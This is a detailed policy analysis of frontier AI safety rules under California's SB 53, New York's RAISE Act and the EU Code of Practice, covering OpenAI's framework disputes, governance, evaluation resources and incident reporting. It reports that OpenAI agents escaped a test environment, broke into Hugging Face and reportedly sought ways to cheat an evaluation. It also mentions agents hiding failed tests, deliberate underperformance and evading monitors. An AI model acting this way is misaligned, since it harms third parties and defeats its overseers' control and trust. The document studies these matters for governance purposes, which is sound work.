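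OpenAI replied that the condition in the harm column also applies to the safeguards column. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson added that the model had completed the full testing and governance process. The spokesperson also said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the opinions of internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model at this level needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

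The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. Nolan quoted him as saying that a company can pick its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

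OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Elsewhere in the Preparedness Framework, the company describes choosing safeguards by first working out how a harm could come about and then looking for measures against it. If this harm requires both hacking skill and autonomy, a model without autonomy wouldn't need the safeguards. There was also some evidence that the model was limited, as it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

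The critics' reading still fits the text better. OpenAI lists several arguments it could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. Lack of autonomy therefore looks like an argument for OpenAI to make in a safeguards report, which its Safety Advisory Group would then review, rather than a reason to skip the report. The AI Lab Watch post, written long before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, says that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

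OpenAI also handled the two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy, even though it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this and wrote there that the simulated attacks suggested improved autonomy over long tasks.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months, but it checked their actions only afterwards. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a report on safeguards for internal use, because it couldn't prevent harm. If the critics are right about the wording, the company should have built a better safeguard before its staff used the model on a large scale. A safety employee who wanted real-time monitoring could have cited the table when asking for it.

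SB 53 may treat OpenAI's public statements differently from its compliance with the framework. If a court found the wording ambiguous, the statements would probably count as reasonable, but the court would still have to decide whether the company had complied. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November 2026, the office sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

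People drafting a framework can avoid this problem by stating each rule's conditions explicitly. OpenAI could have settled the question in advance by adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to one cell of a table. Instead, the company interpreted its own unclear rule once the model was ready, and chose the reading that let the launch go ahead.

### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI describes tiers from 1 to 3 for each risk except manipulation, for which it has not defined tiers yet. A model at Tier 2 for loss of control, for example, can do the work of a human expert on long tasks and reliably evade detection, including by people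 who monitor its written reasoning.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had not assigned tiers to any major model since publishing the framework. Those models included a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards had no sections matching the four categories and didn't mention the tiers.

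OpenAI had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework instead. It again told Fortune that it was confident it complied with SB 53, and pointed to the findings in its system cards and frameworks. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. It didn't explain the missing tiers in the statements that Forlini quoted.

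For some risks, the omission makes little difference. OpenAI copied the upper tiers for cyber and biological risk almost word for word from the levels in its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and a reader who compares the two documents can work out that this means Tier 3. For manipulation, OpenAI had warned that its approach was exploratory and that it preferred to monitor models after release. Manipulation also falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

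Loss of control is the serious gap. The Midas Project noted that the Preparedness Framework does not assess it, so readers can't translate a rating from one document to the other. The public also had an obvious reason to want an assessment, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and got onto the internet.

The wording of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the company a partial defence. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI studied the risk in another way and judged the tiers impracticable.

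But in the same passage, OpenAI writes without that qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for GPT-6 Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result by the day of release. If it made no estimate, it probably didn't follow its framework. OpenAI may have complied with both if it published the summary somewhere other than the system card, but neither its replies nor the Midas Project's complaint mentioned such a document.

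This allegation is stronger than the one in February, which depended on a disputed point of grammar. This time the Midas Project only had to look for a result and report that it was missing. An employee could raise the same problem before a launch by asking who is writing the section on loss of control. If nobody is, the company has to assign someone or find a reason not to.

### Two documents

In February, OpenAI argued about what its Preparedness Framework meant, but its replies in Fortune didn't question whether SB 53 made the framework binding. By September, the company had a separate framework for complying with the law. OpenAI (2026) announced that the Preparedness Framework would continue to guide how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new framework would apply the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to "specific regulatory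 obligations".

Anthropic had already made a similar split. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also had safety frameworks before the law took effect, but it is less clear whether any of them keeps a separate text for regulators.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the company's May 2026 text differ in ways that matter to its staff, as the table shows.

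| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal role | OpenAI's own policy | Its framework under SB 53, and the public summary of its framework under the Code |
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main risks | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber offence; manipulation; loss of control |
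| Response to the highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific response; a general rule against releasing models with unacceptable risk |
| Employees' access to results | May request a summary of test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | None mentioned |

The company may be keeping a legal minimum beside a more ambitious policy, and there are good reasons to do so. If every sentence of a voluntary policy became enforceable, the company would have to cut anything it wasn't sure it could deliver, and the policy would soon shrink to the minimum anyway. A separate voluntary policy lets researchers keep setting difficult goals. OpenAI also points out that its policy doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power, so it can cover a dangerous model that SB 53 leaves out. The company also needed a document for the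 EU, since the AI Office was about to gain its enforcement powers.

On the other reading, OpenAI has kept the binding text separate from its real decisions. The binding text covers more risks and smaller disasters, but it commits the company to less when a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI copied the highest cyber threshold into the binding text but left out the promise to halt development. GPT-6 Astra reached that threshold within months. OpenAI may well have specified adequate safeguards by then. If it hadn't, it would have broken a promise in the voluntary document, which SB 53's duty to comply probably doesn't cover. The new binding text also omits the requirement at issue in February, for misalignment safeguards during large-scale internal use.

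The September system cards support the second reading. OpenAI reported its ratings under the Preparedness Framework, which suggests that the people deciding on the release were using that document. If the company had also worked through the binding framework before launching GPT-6 Astra, it could easily have published the tiers. OpenAI may have assigned them and recorded them only in its confidential report to the AI Office, but Californian readers would still lack the summaries that SB 53 requires.

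SB 53 may still apply to a voluntary safety policy that a company keeps separate from its legally required framework. The law bars misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the required framework. OpenAI could violate it, for example, by claiming in its voluntary Preparedness Framework to be doing something it had stopped doing. But the company could invoke the good-faith exception, and it is harder to challenge a company for breaking a promise than for falsely describing what it does now.

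For safety staff, it matters a great deal which document contains a commitment. An OpenAI employee who wants to see the test results for a new model can cite the Preparedness Framework, but has to rely on the company's goodwill if a manager refuses. Staff could try to get the important promises moved into the Frontier Governance Framework, which is binding. Adding one sentence that commits OpenAI to apply the safeguards its Preparedness Framework lists for each level of capability would achieve most of this. The legal department, which oversees changes to the binding text, would probably object that this defeats the purpose of having two documents. Staff could at least ask it which of the safeguards the company isn't willing to promise.

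## Duties to assign responsibility and provide resources

A company that has promised to test its models must still decide who runs the tests, how much computing power they get and who has to consider the results. The Code covers these decisions in the three measures of Commitment 8 and in an appendix on model evaluation. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Safety and Security chapter as a whole sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. California's SB 53 requires much less on this subject.

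### Who is responsible for what

Measure 8.1 requires a company that has signed the Code to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, from the board down to the teams that build models. It divides the work into four roles:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- **Ownership:** managing the risks themselves and leading the response to serious incidents.
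- **Support and monitoring:** helping the owners, checking on them and conducting risk assessments.
- **Assurance:** telling the board, or another independent body, whether all of this is adequate.

Samwald and colleagues also describe one arrangement that counts as compliance unless there is reason to think otherwise. A board committee provides oversight. The executives who run research or product are responsible for the risks and delegate parts of that responsibility to the managers below them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and must not also run research or product. A head of internal audit, or someone similar, reports to the board on whether the system works. Smaller companies can use a simpler version. Banks have long divided risk management in much the same way and call it the "three lines of defence".

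It helps safety staff when the head of product, rather than the head of safety, is responsible for the risk. If a model turns out to help people make weapons, the head of product can't blame the safety team for failing to stop the launch, because managing that risk was the head of product's job.

The separate executive probably matters more. If the evaluators report to a head of research who is eager to release the model, a worrying result reaches the chief executive through someone with a reason to play it down. Under the Code's arrangement, the result goes through an executive who is responsible for the risk assessment and not for releasing products. A company that left its evaluators under the head of research would at least have to explain why.

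The Code lets the company choose who decides whether the risks are acceptable. It therefore doesn't give the chief risk officer a veto, and the company could overrule that officer's objections to every launch.

### Resources and risk culture

Under Measure 8.2, a company's management bodies must oversee the resources given to people with these responsibilities. The resources must be appropriate to the risks and include staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. The Code's glossary treats a list that follows "including", or another form of that word, as a minimum. A company therefore couldn't give its risk team a generous salary budget but no computing power.

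Only people with an assigned responsibility can use this measure. A group that studies how training produces deception may do some of the company's most valuable safety work, but it has a weak claim to resources if the company's allocation mentions only evaluators and incident responders. Such a group should try to be added to the allocation before it asks for money.

Measure 8.2 has two other gaps. First, the head of research also has an assigned responsibility, as a risk owner, so a company might count money it gives the research department for safeguards toward this duty. Second, "management body" covers executives as well as the board, so a company could argue that its executives may oversee the budget without showing it to the board. The Code's model arrangement for general oversight of risk specifies a board committee or an independent body, but Measure 8.2 does not.

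Under Measure 8.3, companies should promote a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible for risk take a "reasoned and balanced approach". The measure lists signs of such a culture. For example, leaders explain the framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and the people who assess risk have enough independence and the right incentives to judge it without bias. Other signs concern internal reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

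One sign is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. A safety team could ask for such a survey, which costs almost nothing. If it shows that only a third of evaluators feel free to challenge a launch decision, leaders will find that result harder to dismiss than a complaint from one unhappy employee. The team could also ask the company to stop tying evaluators' bonuses to launch dates.

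### What evaluators should get

Measure 8.2 gives no amounts. Appendix 3 of the Code is more useful to a team that needs to put a figure in a budget. Besides the qualifications and the 20 working days, it lists what evaluators need in order to do the job properly:

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version refuses little, so testers can find out what the model is able to do.
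- **Information,** such as the system prompt, relevant training data and the results of past tests.
- **Time** to design or adapt the tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. The 20 days are meant for all of this, so a company can't count only the days when the tests are running.
- **Computing power** for long runs, for several runs at once and for repeats.
- **Staff and engineering support,** including people to look for software bugs or refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is.

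The appendix also sets quality standards that cost money to meet. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. Evaluators must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms during the test, and they must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers they are worried about. If a criminal group could realistically spend weeks building tools around the model, a team with two days and no engineers can't meet that last standard.

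Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model, with adequate access, time and resources. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company can go without outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to one already accepted as safe and scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. This will rarely apply to a new flagship model, since companies usually release those because they are more capable. The second is when the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of outside evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

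The company must tell the AI Office what resources the outsiders received, or arrange for the outsiders to report this themselves. If the outsiders report it and had too little time, the AI Office will learn this from someone who doesn't work for the company.

These standards apply to the full risk assessment, which a company must complete before it puts a model on the EU market and repeat after certain later changes. During training, the company may run quicker tests that don't have to meet these standards. A team can therefore cite the appendix when preparing for a launch, but not to get a thorough check halfway through training.

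### How a budget request might read

Suppose four people test a company's models for hacking ability. They have 40 simulated attacks and enough computing power to run each one once. They want more before the next release, and send this to the chief risk officer:

> We need 20 business days with the final version of the model, enough computing power to run each of our 40 simulations five times, and two engineers for the same period. With the last model we could repeat only a few tests, and the second run often gave a different result. We also found out late that six apparent failures came from a broken tool. We can't reliably tell which risk tier the new model is in from one run per test. Appendix 3.4 of the Code requires adequate computing power, including for repeats, and engineering support to find faults like these. It gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.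 Our report to the AI Office has to describe the resources we had. If we can't have all of this, could you tell us by Friday which part to drop? We will then describe the smaller test in the report and propose a wider safety margin.

The last sentence is probably the most effective. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that accounts for weaknesses in its tests. If a test is poorly funded, the company should therefore assume that the model is more dangerous than its scores suggest. That could mean stronger safeguards or a later launch, so the head of product may decide that it is cheaper to fund four more runs of each simulation.

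The request also means that a manager who refuses has to choose which of the three requested items the team will do without. That choice will be on file if the AI Office later asks why the test was so small.

The manager can still reply that the budget is already adequate. If 30 of the 40 simulations give the same result every time, repeating only the other ten may be a sensible compromise, and the team should be ready for it. The Code will provide little support for a request for ten times last year's budget that doesn't explain what the extra runs would reveal.

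The appendix also supports only evaluation. It would have done little to help the OpenAI team that struggled to get its promised computing power, because most of that team's work wasn't testing models for release. The team would have had to rely on Measure 8.2, which is much vaguer.

### How much the wording binds

The key word is "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This helps safety staff a little, because a company defending a small budget has to claim that it is enough for that purpose, not merely that it is normal or convenient. But the finance department can also use the word "necessary" to ask safety staff to prove that they couldn't manage with less.

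Under the presumption in Measure 8.1, a company that copies the model arrangement is in a fairly safe position. A company without a separate risk executive hasn't necessarily broken the Code, but it loses the benefit of the presumption and must still define clear responsibilities for all four roles. The Code therefore doesn't require a chief risk officer, but an employee who wants one can say that appointing one is the easiest way to show compliance.

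Measure 8.3 is even weaker. It lists signs of a healthy culture only as examples, joined by "and/or", so a company could decline to run a staff survey and cite other evidence instead. Staff can use the list to start a conversation, but they would find it hard to show that a company had violated the measure.

A signatory can't always choose the loosest reading, because the Code's recitals have signatories recognise that its commitments should be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once every 12 months after a model goes on the market. The review must list any cases in which the company didn't follow its framework, with the reasons. If those cases create a risk of further lapses, the company must make a plan to fix the problem. A team that got eight days when the framework promised 20 can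 ask for its case to be listed. If a manager refuses this modest request, the review will omit something it is supposed to contain.

### California asks for a description

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that it carries out the rest of the framework. The law has no equivalent of Measure 8.2 or Appendix 3. It doesn't mention budgets, computing power or the independence of the people who assess risk, so a company could probably comply by including a short paragraph about a committee.

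But that paragraph would be as binding as the rest of the framework, so safety staff at a company that hasn't signed the Code can try to copy the Code's wording on staff, money and computing power into the paragraph.

METR has already drafted some of these provisions in its example framework. Under it, the board committee meets at least quarterly, and its members have expertise in risk and can take serious concerns to the rest of the board without going through the chief executive. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and may interview researchers and attend meetings. Employees can comment anonymously on reports by outside experts.

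The example is especially detailed about the information that people responsible for risk should be able to get. This includes whether the company's internal models are far more capable than the public knows, how much computing power goes to projects kept secret within the company, and whether a small group of employees could end up controlling very powerful systems with little oversight. A safety team can easily miss a risk if nobody tells it that a project exists, and extra staff wouldn't fix that.

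METR writes that it doesn't believe the example document is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Staff can use sentences from it, but their lawyers may point to that disclaimer.

### OpenAI gives its lawyers control of updates

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how little a company may publish on this subject, since its section on responsibility takes up less than a page. The section makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

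OpenAI doesn't name an executive there to own the risks, or a separate one to monitor them, and it makes no commitment about staff or computing power. The full version that it gives the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. Lawyers could argue about whether that reference makes the appendix binding.

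The Irish board may fit the Code's definition of a supervisory body, but the framework doesn't show that it has any practical control. OpenAI doesn't say whether the board can stop a release or how a researcher in San Francisco would bring a concern to it. If the American parent makes the decisions and the Irish board is only told about them, the board's oversight is mostly formal.

The rules for changing the framework are more specific. The following can propose an update:

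- the Safety Advisory Group;
- the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness;
- the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer;
- the general counsel;
- executive leadership.

This gives several safety leaders standing. A researcher who wants a new testing commitment can start by finding a sponsor on the list, without having to persuade the chief executive first. The head of preparedness, whose team measures dangerous capabilities, would be an obvious choice.

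The legal function then oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs to stay state-of-the-art and adequate. It works with "relevant internal stakeholders", but OpenAI doesn't commit it to answering proposals or recording why it rejected them. Material updates go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board "for oversight". The framework doesn't make either board responsible for approving them, and a proposal that the lawyers reject may never reach a board.

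Lawyers should be involved because a badly worded sentence can create an unintended liability. But whether a test for hacking ability is still state-of-the-art is a technical question. A better arrangement might let lawyers decide how to word a commitment and safety leaders decide whether the company needs it. At a minimum, safety leaders could ask that boards see rejected proposals once a year.

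### How other companies assign responsibility

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found provisions on accountability in all 12 policies it examined. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, including some for risk governance, and the median overall score was 18%. The highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The criteria came from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores aren't surprising for companies that had only recently begun to write such documents.

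In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, made a more detailed comparison of eight companies' frameworks with the measures in Commitment 8. Three Chinese companies had no public framework. Meta left release decisions to a "leadership team" without making clear who was on it.

The next comparison, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), used evidence up to 3 June. The table shows its findings for the five companies that had published frameworks. For OpenAI, the index used the Preparedness Framework, not the newer document for regulators.

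| Company | Signed the Safety and Security chapter | Who approves a release | Who advises on or monitors risk | Audit of the framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer; the chief executive has the final say on the risk assessment | Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of procedures, about once a year |
| OpenAI | Yes | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Security controls only |
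| Google DeepMind | Yes | An unnamed "governance function" | No executive or committee specified | None described |
| Meta | No | Chief AI Officer | Director of Alignment and Risk | None described |
| xAI | Yes | Not defined | No body named, though individual risks have owners | None described |

Meta changed the most between the two comparisons. In its April 2026 framework, Meta names the people who make decisions and promises the Director of Alignment and Risk enough "human, financial, and computational resources" for state-of-the-art work on risk. That promise is very close to Measure 8.2, although Meta refused to sign the Code. If Meta also relies on this framework in California, the state can enforce the promise to give the director computing power.

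But the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who approves releases. If that officer also runs model development, as the title suggests, Meta lacks the separation between managing risk and developing products that the Code's model arrangement requires. Even with plenty of computing power, the director may have to take every objection to the person who wants to launch.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models and is responsible for ensuring the work has sufficient resources. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing larger risks. In other cases, the company informs them of the decision, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether they could veto it. These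 rules are in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so staff may not be able to cite them as legal duties.

Google DeepMind and xAI have signed the chapter, but their public frameworks give employees less detail than Meta's about who is in charge. They may have given the AI Office fuller versions, since signatories must provide their frameworks unredacted. An employee at either company can reasonably ask to see the document that assigns the four roles. If there isn't one, the company will have trouble showing that it complies with Measure 8.1, even on a loose reading of "appropriate".

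Safety staff can cite other companies' practices when they argue for changes at their own. The Code requires a signatory's framework to be at least state-of-the-art, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. Because the definition includes governance, staff can compare companies' procedures as well as their technical work. If Anthropic pays outsiders to check every year whether it followed its own procedures, an employee at Google DeepMind can ask why their company has no such audit. The company may answer that one competitor's practice doesn't set the standard for everyone, but that answer will get weaker if others adopt the same practice.

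## Duties to report incidents and risk assessments to government

These laws also require developers to report certain events and risks to a public authority, whereas arguments about budgets and release decisions mostly stay inside the company. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. In New York, they will go to the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and in the EU they go to the AI Office.

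### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

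A company does not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model's weights unless someone dies or is injured as a result. Only the deception category covers a warning sign that comes before any harm, and it requires a difficult judgment about whether the deception makes a disaster more likely. For example, a coding agent that hides a failed test from its supervisor has deceived someone, but it hasn't obviously increased that risk.

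SB 53's employee protections use a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it damages property. That definition helps decide which employees the law protects but doesn't affect what the company must report.

The Code requires reports of "serious incidents", a term it takes from the AI Act. The Act's definition (summarised by Agent Liability EU) covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights obligations under EU law, or serious damage to property or the environment. A single death counts as a serious incident, and the Code also includes serious harm to a person's mental health.

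The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition doesn't mention them, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority. A company whose agent copied another firm's files could argue that it didn't have to report this because the copying did no serious damage to property. Staff who argued that it did have to report would probably have the better case, since the deadline would have little purpose if a breach counted only when it also caused one of the harms the Act lists.

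### Deadlines

| Law | Event | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours to a law enforcement or public safety agency, as well as the 72-hour report |
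| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| The Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

When a reporting deadline starts to run matters almost as much as its length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and a slow company might say it hasn't discovered one until its lawyers have finished classifying the event. New York leaves less room for such delay. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A detailed message from an engineer could therefore start the 72 hours. Under the Code, the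 company counts from the day it becomes aware of its model's involvement, and it must report even if it only has good reason to suspect that the model caused the harm.

The reports also differ in how much work they take. California's reporting form asks for the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model, which a lawyer could write in an hour. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a report to set out the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days. Few people outside the safety and engineering teams could write the final report, because it must include a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards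 that failed.

### Who decides whether to report

Suppose an engineer who monitors AI agents notices at nine on a Friday evening that an agent in training has logged in to a hospital's server. Nobody knows yet what the agent did. If it interrupted treatment and a patient got hurt, the company may have to report the incident in California, New York and the EU, and the New York report could be due by nine on Monday evening. If patients are still in danger, the company has one day to warn the authorities. If the agent only read some files, the company probably doesn't have to report to California, but it may have to report a serious breach to the EU's AI Office within five days.

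The company can't tell which of these deadlines applies until someone has read the agent's logs and spoken to the hospital. The engineer can therefore ask for a lawyer and two colleagues to work through the weekend, and it would be risky for a manager to delay the work until next week. Without a reporting duty, the engineer might have filed a ticket and heard back on Wednesday.

The Code gives staff arguments for preparing before an incident happens. Signatories commit to resourcing their incident processes in proportion to the severity of the incident and their model's involvement. They also recognise that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices the incident, and that companies can't reconstruct it afterwards. A team that wants to keep agent logs for six months instead of two weeks can quote that passage to the finance department. Companies must also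 keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

An incident counts as resolved only after the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. If the company delays these measures, it must keep sending the AI Office an update every four weeks. An engineering manager may decide to fix a broken monitoring system because that is easier than repeatedly explaining the delay.

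Company lawyers may hesitate to report incidents because they fear that a report admits wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not such an admission. Safety staff can cite this to lawyers who hesitate.

The legal department can still classify events without asking the safety team. In California this may take only a minute, because the test is whether anyone was hurt, and usually no one was. Staff can limit this by proposing a detailed incident procedure for the safety framework. The procedure could require a named member of the safety team to help classify each event. It could also require the company to give written reasons whenever it decides not to report, which would be awkward if the facts favored reporting.

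### Summaries of risk from internal use

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of frontier models. Developers must send these summaries every three months, unless they tell the Office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule.

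Regular reporting deadlines help staff draw attention to an internal model. For example, three weeks before the next summary is due, a team can ask what the summary will include about a new agent that half the engineers already use.

The duty applies to "any" assessment a company makes, though, so a company that makes none has nothing to summarise. Taken alone, this duty gives companies an incentive not to assess risks. If a researcher proposes to test whether an internal model could disable the company's monitoring, a cautious lawyer will notice that the company would have to describe the result to the state.

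Companies must follow a safety framework that covers internal use, and this duty mostly closes this gap if the framework is specific. If a company promised in its framework to assess every model before wide internal use and then skipped one, it would have broken the framework, even though it had no assessment to summarise.

A company that promised to assess internal use only "where appropriate" might go a year without an assessment and send the state nothing. Staff can try to prevent this by asking for a clause such as "We will assess every frontier model that more than 50 employees use, at least once a quarter." An assessment would then be due about as often as the summary.

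Even a company that assesses its models regularly could send the state a vague summary. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the summary and doesn't expressly let the Office demand the full assessment.

The public can't check the summaries either. SB 53 exempts them and the incident reports from California's public records law, and requires the Office to restrict access to reports on internal use. There is good reason for this, since a description of how a model evaded monitoring could help someone repeat it. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. But outsiders can't compare confidential filings the way the Midas Project compared published documents to find OpenAI's missing risk tiers. If a summary leaves out a worrying result, the company's own employees may be the only people who can tell.

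From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report could be very short. The Governor of California cited dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' platforms, but few of them may meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

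### The Code's Model Reports

The AI Office receives much more detail than California does. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report must describe the model, its test results, its safeguards, the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it, whereas California gives companies more room to redact their public transparency reports.

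The company must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will come out in less than a month, or if the model qualifies under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already accepted as safe. A company may also deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, so the full test results may reach the AI Office three weeks after the public gets the model. The company must still send an interim report explaining why it is going ahead with the launch.

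For safety staff, the most useful part of the report may be a list of the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A team could write, "This conclusion assumes that the model can't reach the internet during internal tests." If a model later reaches the internet during those tests, the company has grounds to update the report and repeat the full risk assessment. The team could then reopen the decision by pointing to a sentence that everyone approved months earlier, when it seemed uncontroversial.

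Near misses can also require an update. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If an agent escapes from a test but does no damage, the company may therefore need a new risk assessment in Europe, even though nobody has to file an incident report. SB 53 has no category for near misses.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. They had escaped from the test environment and were reportedly looking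 for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

An AI company in California lost control of models that then attacked another company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its law on catastrophic AI risk. There were no reported deaths or injuries, so the categories for stolen weights and loss of control didn't apply. Nothing suggested harm close to $1 billion or 50 casualties.

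The deception category comes closest to covering the event. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and the exclusion for tests may not have applied, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability and hadn't designed the evaluation to make models deceive it. But a lawyer could answer that the agents exploited a security flaw without deceiving anyone at OpenAI, or that their escape didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. An employee could reasonably have argued that the event was reportable, but that argument will be harder to make next time because the state has taken the other view.

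The rules on internal use may still have applied. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal models after the escape, it had to send the state a summary when the next one was due. The summary would be confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, while companies often test models they haven't released. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in such cases, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

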